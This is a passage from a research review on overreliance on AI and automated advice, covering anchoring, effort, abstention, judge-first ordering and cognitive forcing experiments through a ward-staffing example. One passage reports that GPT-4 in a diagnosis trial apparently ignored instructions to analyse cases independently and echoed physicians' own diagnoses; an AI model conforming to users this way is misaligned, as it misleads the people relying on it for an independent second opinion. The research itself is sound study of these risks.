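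A second plan helps a manager who stopped looking for alternatives, because she no longer has to think of one. But a satisficer, who takes the first plan she finds good enough, will never get to the better plan if the wrong one comes first and is good enough for her. If the experimenter reverses the order, the satisficer should take the better plan, while someone who compares both should choose the same plan in either order.

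Personal sign-off is harder to interpret, because people may check a plan more when they sign it either because the decision feels like theirs or because they expect to answer for it and fear embarrassment. To separate these motives, an experimenter could have managers sign a plan that nobody else will review. Before telling them whether the plan was wrong, she would also need to ask how responsible they feel for it.

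### When people know that the proposal is worthless

People have good reasons to follow a machine that is usually right, but none to follow a number they know is random. If such a number still shifts their estimates, that is strong evidence of anchoring. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told people that the advice they would receive was useless. *Context of advice* reports that it came from a random number generator. In four experiments, people still moved their estimates towards the advice. The effect remained after Schultze and colleagues controlled for how much people intended to use it.

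To run this test with plans, an experimenter could let the manager watch the program make a plan by drawing nurses' names at random. The plan should be plainly unusable, because a manager who settles for any acceptable plan might accept a random one that looked good. The manager then rejects it and writes her own. If managers see different random plans and their own plans resemble the ones they saw, the likely cause is anchoring. Saving effort would be a poor explanation, since they have to write a new plan anyway.

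Even a clear result would not show what causes the anchoring. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons report seven studies with 5,279 people. People were less likely to adjust by a given amount when it was close to the largest adjustment allowed, even though that limit carried no information about the right answer. So people seem to anchor partly because they are reluctant to make a change that looks extreme. A manager might similarly change fewer shifts on a form that allows six changes than on one that allows 20.

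### Does anchoring weaken when a lot of money is at stake?

If people anchor to save effort, a large enough reward should reduce anchoring. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 students in Nairobi, using tasks that reveal four well-known errors of judgment, including anchoring. Each student did one kind of task without a bonus and then another kind for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

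For the anchoring task, students received a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number, so they could see that it carried no information. They then answered questions such as whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate between 0 and 100. An estimate within 2 of the right answer could win the bonus.

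Students spent about 98 seconds on each anchoring question when offered the small bonus and 121 seconds when offered the large one. Across all the tasks, the large bonus increased the time they took by 39%. But the anchor's measured effect barely changed. Each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. At the small-bonus rate, students given an anchor of 80 answered about 29 points higher than those given 20. These results rule out that the large bonus eliminated anchoring, but not that it reduced anchoring by a quarter.

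The students worked longer but stayed just as close to the anchor, so low effort is a poor explanation for the anchoring in this task. Enke and colleagues also say that their result rejects the theory of Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, in which people stop adjusting when further thought is no longer worth the time. That may be too strong, because the theory predicts more adjustment only if people gain from it, and a student with little idea how far away Jupiter is may have seen no way to get within two minutes of the answer.

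The large bonus clearly improved performance only on problems like the bat and ball, where the share of right answers rose by about 10 percentage points. People can easily disprove the tempting answer to these problems if they check it. The bonus did not clearly help with the other tasks, in which students had to judge probabilities or test a rule by turning over cards. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a first impulse but does not give them the right way to look at a harder problem.

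If managers keep accepting a machine's wrong plan when they have much more to gain from rejecting it, saving effort becomes a less likely cause. They may be anchored on the plan, or they may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it, and raising the stakes would not separate these two explanations. An experimenter could test for missing knowledge by showing managers the fault afterwards and asking whether they understand why it matters.

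### When rewards do move people away from an anchor

Rewards may also fail because people do not know whether to adjust their estimates up or down. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson tested this in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* by varying whether people knew the right direction.

In one study, 249 students estimated ten quantities. Half learned whether each answer was above or below a given number, the anchor. For example, they learned that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles. The others had to decide the direction for themselves. Some students in each group could win $100 for the most accurate answers. The prize moved estimates further from the anchor among students who knew the direction (p = 0.03) but not among the others (p = 0.58).

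People who don't know which way to adjust an estimate often think they have already adjusted too far. When students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after considering 1,200 miles, only 27% thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 51% of students who were told which way to adjust.

Simmons and colleagues then showed that a starting value people produce themselves can work the same way. They asked people to estimate either the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human or the average body temperature of a bobcat. They analysed the answers of 225 people who had started from normal human temperature. When these people could revise their estimates for a chance to win a gift card, those estimating the human record moved further from normal temperature, since the record must be higher. Those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved back towards normal human temperature,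 because they didn't know whether a bobcat is warmer or cooler than a person.

The students in Nairobi also had to work out the direction for themselves, so their results do not contradict these findings. But Röseler and colleagues could not confirm that people with less time stay closer to an anchor, which makes it less certain that effort matters even when people know the direction.

A manager who suspects that something is wrong with a plan may be like the people estimating the bobcat's temperature. She does not know whether the ward needs more nurses, fewer nurses or different ones, so a reward may not change her plan in any consistent way. An experimenter could tell half of the managers that the program usually assigns too few nurses, and offer a reward to half of those who were told and half of those who were not. If the reward leads only the informed managers to add nurses, a test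 in which no one was told this would have missed the reward's effect.

### One design with eight groups

An experimenter can test several explanations at once by varying three things independently. Suppose she gives ward managers a set of staffing plans, most of them sound. Half of the managers see the program's plan first, and half write their own first. Half can get the surgical ward's admissions list in one minute, and half need 15. Half sign the final plan alone, and half share the sign-off with the team that runs the program.

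This produces eight groups. The table gives four possible results, as percentages of wrong plans accepted. All the figures are invented.

| Order | Checking | Sign-off | Result A | Result B | Result C | Result D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first | Costly | Shared | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Plan first | Costly | Personal | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Plan first | Cheap | Shared | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
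| Plan first | Cheap | Personal | 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Own plan first | Costly | Shared | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Own plan first | Costly | Personal | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Own plan first | Cheap | Shared | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Own plan first | Cheap | Personal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Result A favours the effort-saving explanation. Managers accept more wrong plans when checking is slow, and the sign-off makes no difference. Writing their own plan first helps only when checking is slow, because some managers will already have fetched the admissions list for that plan and won't have to wait for it again.

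Result B favours the explanation that managers feel less responsible for the decision. In this result, whether managers share the sign-off matters, but how much effort checking takes does not. Writing a plan helps managers who share the sign-off, perhaps because it makes the decision feel more like their own.

In Result C, only the order matters. This counts against the effort and responsibility explanations, but anchoring, truncated search and satisficing could all produce it. To separate these three, the experimenter would run more plan-first groups, some with all the data on one screen, some with two plans in either order, and some with a random plan.

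Result D appears only if the error requires both a slow check and shared sign-off. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and would save the ward 24 minutes on average. A manager who signs alone counts the full 24 minutes and makes the check. One who shares the sign-off may count only half the saving, 12 minutes, as her own concern and skip the check. She would still make a check that took one minute. She would then be weighing effort and responsibility in the same decision, so either making the check quicker or having her sign alone would prevent the error.

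Result D is also much harder to detect. If each manager judges one wrong plan, about 80 managers would give the experimenter an 80% chance of detecting a simple difference between 50% and 20%. The experimenter would need about 250 managers in the four plan-first groups alone to show that laborious checking does more harm when managers share the sign-off. The flight-planning experiment had ten pilots per version.

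Managers who write their own plan also read more about the problem, so another group could spend the same time reading the files, without writing anything, before seeing the program's plan. If this group caught as many wrong plans as the managers who wrote their own, the benefit would come from the reading rather than from committing to a plan.

### What clicks, eye movements and spoken thoughts add

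Two managers can accept the same wrong plan for different reasons, and a record of what they did may show those reasons. One opens every file except the slow admissions list, which suggests she was saving effort. The other reads the list and writes three alternatives, but all borrow nurses from the surgical ward, so the program's plan probably narrowed her ideas.

Clicks show which files a person opened, but not how she used them. Students in the life-support simulation opened all the data they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Eye movements show what a person looked at and for how long, but not what she concluded from it. Neither clicks nor eye movements show how responsible she felt.

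Thinking aloud gives more direct evidence of a person's reasons, but it can mislead too. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, people mentioned adjusting only when they had produced the starting value themselves. Yet the prize that Simmons and colleagues offered led people to move further from values they had been given, which suggests that people can adjust without mentioning it. Having to talk may also make a manager examine a plan more carefully than usual, so an experimenter should include a group that works in silence.

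### When the causes differ or follow one another

An average can hide different causes in different people. Suppose half of the managers accept wrong plans to save effort, the other half accept them because they are anchored, and both groups accept 50% of the wrong plans they see. Making plans easier to check might reduce this to 20% in the first group and leave the second unchanged. The overall rate would fall to 35%, which looks like a modest benefit for everyone.

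Something similar happened with the mammogram software. Earlier studies had found that on average it helped radiologists or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some radiologists on some cases and increased errors by others on other cases. Some of the added errors came from radiologists who said they did not trust it.

Testing each manager under several conditions would help reveal such differences. But each manager would then see several wrong plans, and people who have seen an aid fail tend to check it more carefully. The experimenter can spread the wrong plans among many sound ones and vary their order, though this takes more of each manager's time.

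One cause can also lead to another. The program's plan may draw a manager's attention to the surgical ward, so that she thinks of only one weak alternative. The plan looks good enough by comparison, and she accepts it without a laborious check. Making the check easier might prevent the error, even though the process began when the plan narrowed her attention. A successful change therefore shows where an experimenter can interrupt the process, which may not be where it began.

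## Does it help to delay, withhold or multiply the machine's proposals?

The scheduling program could hide its plan until the ward manager has written her own. It could show her three plans instead of one, or only the facts she needs to make a plan. It could withhold its plan when that plan is likely to be poor, or comment on hers instead of offering one. Each safeguard rests on an assumption about why people accept wrong plans, and may do little if they accept them for a different reason.

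### Making a judgment before seeing the AI's

Requiring the manager to commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's answer could counter anchoring, truncated search and satisficing at once. An interface that only delays the answer doesn't require this commitment.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-ray images of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An image-recognition program that Mars was considering using gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

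Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. With so few people, this difference is weak evidence (one-sided p = 0.07). Findings near the 60% threshold for flagging give a better test, because the program gives nearly the same confidence score to a finding at 58% and one at 62% but flags only the second. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%.

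The second group made nearly all its diagnoses before seeing any flags, so most of its increase must have another cause. Findings just above the line may have been easier to see. The first group's increase was 13 percentage points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of how strongly the flags influenced people.

This influence did little harm overall, because the program was more accurate than the radiologists. It was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its output at once and 90% for those who diagnosed first. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the output at once were slightly more accurate when the program was right (96% versus 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%), though the second difference is well within the margin of error. Diagnosing first therefore seems to have made radiologists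 agree with the program less often, without clearly helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

It did not take longer, though. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image.

### Does a person's own judgment become the new anchor?

People who judge first may stick to their own judgment, just as others stick to the machine's. The radiologists who diagnosed first changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the program.

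The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often they should have changed it. These radiologists disagreed with the program on 11% of findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The program was four percentage points more accurate overall, so the 11% must have split into about 7.5% where the program was right and 3.5% where the radiologists were. The program was therefore right in roughly two out of three disagreements. Even if every change was a correction, the radiologists fixed fewer than one in ten of the mistakes the program could have helped them find.

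This estimate depends on the reference diagnoses, which came from a majority of 10 to 13 experts who often disagreed. But it suggests that showing people the machine's proposal only after they had made their own judgment led to a lot of underreliance. Fogliato and colleagues point out that reopening a finished analysis takes effort and that people find it hard to reverse a decision. If so, the wish to save effort can lead people to keep their own plan as well as to accept a machine's.

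People are sometimes more willing to revise their first judgment. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed cases alone, then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions. Individual physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, so committing first did not fully protect them. The veterinary radiologists saw only flags and percentages, and might have been more willing to reconsider if the program had given reasons.

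### An AI as first or second opinion

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. The physicians used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. In sessions held in December 2024 and January 2025, each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first with ordinary reference sources, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then revised or kept those answers.

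Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 points in favour of AI first, so the trial provides no evidence that answering before seeing the AI's analysis improved the final result. On final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026), but this was one of several secondary comparisons.

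The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. Some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again, since no group revised its answers without the AI.

The AI alone scored about 87%, so physicians usually gained by following it. The trial did not compare the two orders separately for cases where the AI was wrong, which is where having physicians judge first is supposed to help. The answer form may also have weakened the effect of order, because everyone had to list three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Even physicians who saw the AI's analysis first therefore had to consider alternatives.

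The trial also revealed a problem that older programs did not have. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had first proposed. It did in 48% of cases where the AI had received the physician's answers, and in only 3% of matched cases where it had not.

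A second opinion is much less useful if it partly repeats the first. The ward manager might write a poor plan, paste it into a chatbot and treat its agreement as confirmation. A designer can prevent this by having the AI finish its own analysis before it receives hers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for a workflow in which the AI produces a ranked list of diagnoses before inviting the clinician to paste in her reasoning.

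Everett, Bunning and colleagues say their results in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026 journal version) suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, because written cases leave out much of what physicians do in practice.

### Showing the evidence before the summary

The manager could also read the files before seeing the program's plan, without writing a plan of her own. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar change of order with product reviews. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. People rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers had reworded real Amazon summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative.

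The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. If people simply anchored on whatever came first, the reviews should also have lost influence when they came second.

People may have trusted the reviews more. It may also be that a summary adds little once a person has read some of the reviews, while the reviews add detail to a summary. Either way, the result suggests that people who see the underlying evidence first are less easily swayed by the machine's version of it. It does not show that they judge better, because no product had a correct rating. Wang and colleagues also measured how far people's opinions moved just after seeing each source, rather than how much each source affected their final opinion.

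People did not seem to notice how much the summaries had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had influenced them more, while the reverse happened in about 5%. A source can influence someone without being helpful, so the rankings are an imperfect measure of what people noticed. But they suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on the manager to say whether the program's plan has influenced her.

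### Do several proposals help?

Showing several proposals is meant to help people who stop searching too soon or accept the first plan that looks good enough.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from several AIs, but on yes-or-no questions rather than plans. People predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave their own answer, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the test cases, and GPT-4o put the model's reasons into words.

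In this part of the study, with 260 participants, people did better with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Using five AIs did not improve accuracy further. If the AIs had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the models were trained on the same data, so they probably shared many errors, and people did not always follow the majority.

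When all three AIs agreed, people followed them much more often. The table shows what people did when they had first disagreed with the majority of the AIs.

| Task | Switched to the AIs' answer, all three agreed | Switched, AIs split two to one | Kept a right answer against wrong AIs, all three agreed | Kept a right answer, AIs split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
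| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous advice was right more often than divided advice, so people had good reason to follow it. But when all three AIs were wrong, people who had started with the right answer usually gave it up. People who saw five AIs also changed their answers less often on the reoffending and dating tasks when one AI dissented. When the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

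Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that one dissenter eases the pressure to conform. This is plausible, but they did not assign the disagreements at random. The AIs probably disagreed more on ambiguous cases, and the evidence in those cases could have affected how readily people changed their minds. An experimenter could separate the effect of dissent from that of the evidence by showing the same case to some people with a dissenting AI and to others without one.

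One dissenting AI is enough to show people both answers to a yes-or-no question, but three plans can all leave out the best approach. Suppose each of the program's plans has a 10% chance of being bad. If the plans fail for unrelated reasons, all three will be bad on only one weekend in a thousand. But if all three borrow nurses from the surgical ward, a busy Saturday there will make them all fail. The manager is then no safer with three plans than with one, though she may feel safer because she has compared three options and picked the best.

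For this reason, Layton and colleagues advised designers to show pilots the best route of each class. But even a long list can lead people to see the problem too narrowly, as Weasel's did for some military planners. A direct test would show some managers one plan, others three versions of one approach, and others three different approaches, and then count how many in each group noticed a better plan that was not on the screen.

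Several plans also take longer to check than one. If the manager was accepting one wrong plan to save effort, she may choose among three by whatever is easiest to compare, such as cost.

### Giving information but no recommendation

A program can also leave out the plan and show only facts, such as the number of patients expected on the surgical ward. The manager then has no proposal to anchor on or accept too early, and she has to make the decision herself.

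In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this with pilots. Ice on different parts of an aircraft requires different responses, and a pilot who misjudges where it has formed can make the problem worse. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

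Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, and performance fell further with the command display, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Leaving out the recommendation therefore reduced the harm but did not remove it, since a pilot who believes a false report about the ice can still choose the wrong response.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, found a similar trade-off. More automation improved routine performance, but people did worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when automation extended from analysing information to selecting an action.

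In the life-support experiment, leaving out the list of repairs made little difference, probably because the diagnosis largely determined the repair. The difference between informing and recommending matters more when the same facts allow several plans. If the program shows the manager that two surgical nurses are free this weekend, it is in effect recommending a plan.

Withholding the plan also gives up its benefits. In Case 2 of the flight-planning experiment, a display that showed the winds without a route would have helped only the pilots who looked at it.

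### An AI that sometimes stays silent

A program can withhold only the plans with the lowest confidence scores, which researchers call abstention. The manager then has to make her own plan, so she can't accept a bad one from the program, whichever of the five explanations is right. She faces the same risks as before whenever the program does offer a plan.

How much withholding plans helps depends on whether the program withholds the bad ones. Suppose its plans are good on 90 weekends in 100, and the manager accepts every plan she sees but would staff only 80 weekends in 100 well on her own. If the program withholds its plans on 20 weekends, including eight of the ten when its plan is bad, she gets 78 good weekends from the program and 16 on her own, for a total of 94. If it withholds plans on 20 weekends at random, she gets 72 and 16, or 88, which is fewer than the 90 she would get if it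 never withheld a plan. The estimate of 94 may be too high, because the weekends that are hard for the program may also be hard for her.

Withholding some advice could also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. People chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Half of the recruits were assigned to an AI that advised on every decision, and the other half to one that gave no advice on two of the middle four. The second group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the experimenters chose at random which two decisions got no advice. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

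Among people who rated themselves highly on financial skill, acceptance of this final advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes been silent and 38.2% if it had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after silence (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Self-rated experts who got constant advice accepted less of it as the session went on. Occasional silence seems to have prevented this decline, but it did not increase their trust in the AI.

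Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tired the self-rated experts, because they had to keep weighing it against their own opinions. The self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI was sometimes silent. But burden accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained, and people rated their burden only after the task. On the two decisions where one AI was silent, the other recommended a good option even to people who had already chosen a different good one. This needless contradiction may have led some self-rated experts to stop listening. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they had only 115 self-rated experts.

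The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment shows that abstention can reduce underreliance among confident people, but it could not test overreliance. The same increase in acceptance would be harmful if the AI's remaining advice were often wrong.

### Commenting on the person's own plan

A critiquing system lets the person do the work and points out possible mistakes. Like own-judgment-first presentation, it keeps the machine's plan from shaping her first ideas. It also partly answers the objection that she will cling to her own judgment, because it shows her what is wrong with that judgment instead of just offering another one.

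Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) evaluated a system that critiques a person's work as they do it in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*. Its users were blood-bank technologists, who have to identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react with donated blood. As the technologists worked through test cases on a computer, the system checked for skipped steps, conclusions that did not fit the test results, and unlikely answers. It commented on intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so a technologist could correct an early mistake before building on it.

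Technologists who received these comments did significantly better than a group that used the computer without them, and they made no misdiagnoses on three of the four test cases. This is encouraging for tasks with known rules and a right answer. A program that criticises staffing plans would need criteria for a bad plan, and if those criteria leave out how busy the surgical ward is, the program will not point out that a manager has ignored it. The physicians' trial adds a reason for caution with language models, since an AI that adjusts its own diagnoses to match a physician's may also criticise too gently.

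When the program critiques a manager's plan, she still has to make the plan herself, and she may make it less carefully once she expects the program to catch her mistakes. She could also take a lack of criticism as a sign that the plan is sound, much as people miss problems when an alarm fails to go off.

### Offering evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023) proposed a similar approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He argues that people have little reason to consider other options when a system recommends an answer and then explains it. He suggests that people instead name the options they are considering and the machine supply evidence for and against each. For example, the manager might ask about borrowing surgical nurses and learn that two are free but their ward expects a busy Saturday.

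Showing the faults of the machine's preferred plan alongside a rival plan should help most if people accept wrong plans because they think mainly of facts that support those plans, as in the selective-accessibility account of anchoring. It should also help people who reject a rival plan over a single fault, because they can see that the machine's plan has faults too.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong AI output than people who received a recommendation. The group given evidence was also slightly more likely to reject good advice. This is early support for the approach, but participants didn't have to think of an answer themselves because the possible answers were known in advance.

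The ward manager does have to come up with the options herself. If she asks only about different pairs of surgical nurses, the program will give her balanced evidence about each pair, and she may never consider postponing two admissions. The program could suggest postponing them, but then it would be showing her its own proposal again.

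## Does it help to make people question, justify or check?

A designer can also leave the program's plan as it is but make the ward manager wait, answer a question about the plan or write down why she accepts it before she can approve it. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it is meant to make people think about the problem or the proposal. The idea comes partly from medicine, where clinicians use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. A milder safeguard is to warn the manager that people tend to rely on computers too much.

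Most of these safeguards take up time and attention, whatever kind of thinking their designers hope to produce. So a safeguard can work even if its designers are wrong about why people accept bad plans.

### Waiting, asking and deciding first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

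Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of an AI aid that didn't show its suggestion at once. In the first, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The study compared these with two versions that showed the suggestion with an explanation immediately, and with a version that had no AI.

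People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing functions than when the explained suggestion appeared immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions on problems where they would have done better without the AI. The versions that reduced overreliance the most also got the worst ratings for ease of use, liking and trust.

The forcing functions helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. They seem to have given willing people a chance to think, because steps that forced thinking should have helped most the people who would otherwise have avoided it. The result fits the effort account, provided that people try to save mental effort separately from time. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by not thinking, but she still saves the effort.

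The three steps changed only when, or whether, people saw the AI's suggestion. None asked people to question it, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who later tested forcing functions on plans, describe the experiment as if people had to consider why the AI might be wrong. All three steps gave people a chance to study the meal first, which could also reduce anchoring, truncated search or satisficing. The overall result therefore supports interrupting people, but it doesn't show which of these causes the interruption affected.

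Another kind of forcing function gives people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong answers. But according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, they did so only compared with no explanation, and showing the complete solution worked better still. If people benefited mainly from having to think, partial explanations should have worked better than complete solutions. The result fits the effort account better, because a complete solution is easier to check, as mazes were when the path was shown.

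### When forcing functions fail

*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing functions in an experiment on psychiatric emergencies. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise it, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. The forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that these recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking.

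*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* shows how such a bias can spread from a machine to people. In its experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

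One possible reason for the failure is that the bias appears only when someone compares many cases. Each recommendation to call the police may look defensible on its own, so thinking hard about one emergency may not reveal the bias. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether people were saving effort, because more effort would not have helped them.

Changing the machine's output did help in the experiment with the clinicians. People's decisions remained unbiased when the biased AI flagged information about the case instead of recommending an action. The two experiments used different participants and materials, so this does not prove that flags work better than forcing functions. But it suggests that changing the output may prevent an error that reviewers cannot catch.

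### Asking what the plan assumes

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on whole plans. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. One had an unsuitable step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps. In each case, the draft repeated the plan's error.

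Participants rated how ready the plan and the draft were to use. Some then had to answer a prompt. An assumptions prompt asked them to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A "what if" prompt asked them to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. In the ward manager's case, the assumptions prompt might make her notice that the plan depends on a quiet surgical ward, and the "what if" prompt might make her imagine that one of the borrowed nurses calls in sick. Everyone then rated the plan and the draft again and wrote feedback on both.

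People who answered the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered the "what if" prompt accepted the most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple tests). But neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the gap could exist partly because the "what if" prompt led people to accept more flawed plans.

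The p-value also overstates the evidence. The effect size that Ghosh and colleagues report matches a test that treats the 285 answers, three from each of the 95 people in these two groups, as if they came from 285 different people. Someone who misses the error in one plan is probably more likely to miss the error in another, so three answers from one person carry less information than answers from three people.

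Ghosh and colleagues also ran a regression that allows for repeated answers, as well as for differences between tasks and in people's attitudes. It covers accuracy on all five tasks, including the two without errors, and it reverses the order of the groups:

| Prompt | People | Rank for accuracy in the raw results | Adjusted accuracy, as published | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
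| Assumptions | 45 | Best | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 59 | Second | 42% | 58% |
| None | 60 | Third | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 50 | Worst | 58% | 42% |

In the regression as published, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered the assumptions prompt as for people without a prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Yet the paper describes the regression as consistent with the raw results.

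Ghosh and colleagues may have coded right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right when they ran the regression. People were less accurate on flawed plans in the raw results but more accurate on them in the regression, which supports this guess. If they did reverse the coding, the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt after all. But the appendix gives a p-value of 0.33 for that comparison after correction for multiple tests, and the correction could not have raised it that far from 0.002. Until someone reanalyses the data, the experiment is poor evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

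It also does not establish why the assumptions prompt might help. GPT-4o wrote the answer options, such as "the AI assumed that the surgical ward is quiet", so the prompt gave people new information about the plan as well as a reason to think about it. The "what if" prompt used a fixed template and gave no such information.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people while they worked through some of the tasks. Both prompts often led them back to source documents they had hardly looked at. One person skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. After the prompt about assumptions, this person returned to one step of the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the source document did not contain. This fits truncated search, because the prompt got the person to look at evidence again.

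The prompts did not clearly produce the kinds of thinking that Ghosh and colleagues intended. The assumptions prompt was meant to make people analyse arguments, and the "what if" prompt was meant to make them test alternatives. In the main experiment, when people described how the prompts had influenced them, the assumptions group most often showed signs of testing alternatives, and the "what if" group most often showed signs of analysing arguments. This difference was not statistically significant, but the results don't support the idea that each prompt worked through the kind of thinking it was designed to produce.

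People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### Writing down a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested written reasons in a university data science class. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 give each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four flawed. The flawed ones recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and a structure that did not suit a proposal.

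The main comparison involved 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Of these, 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

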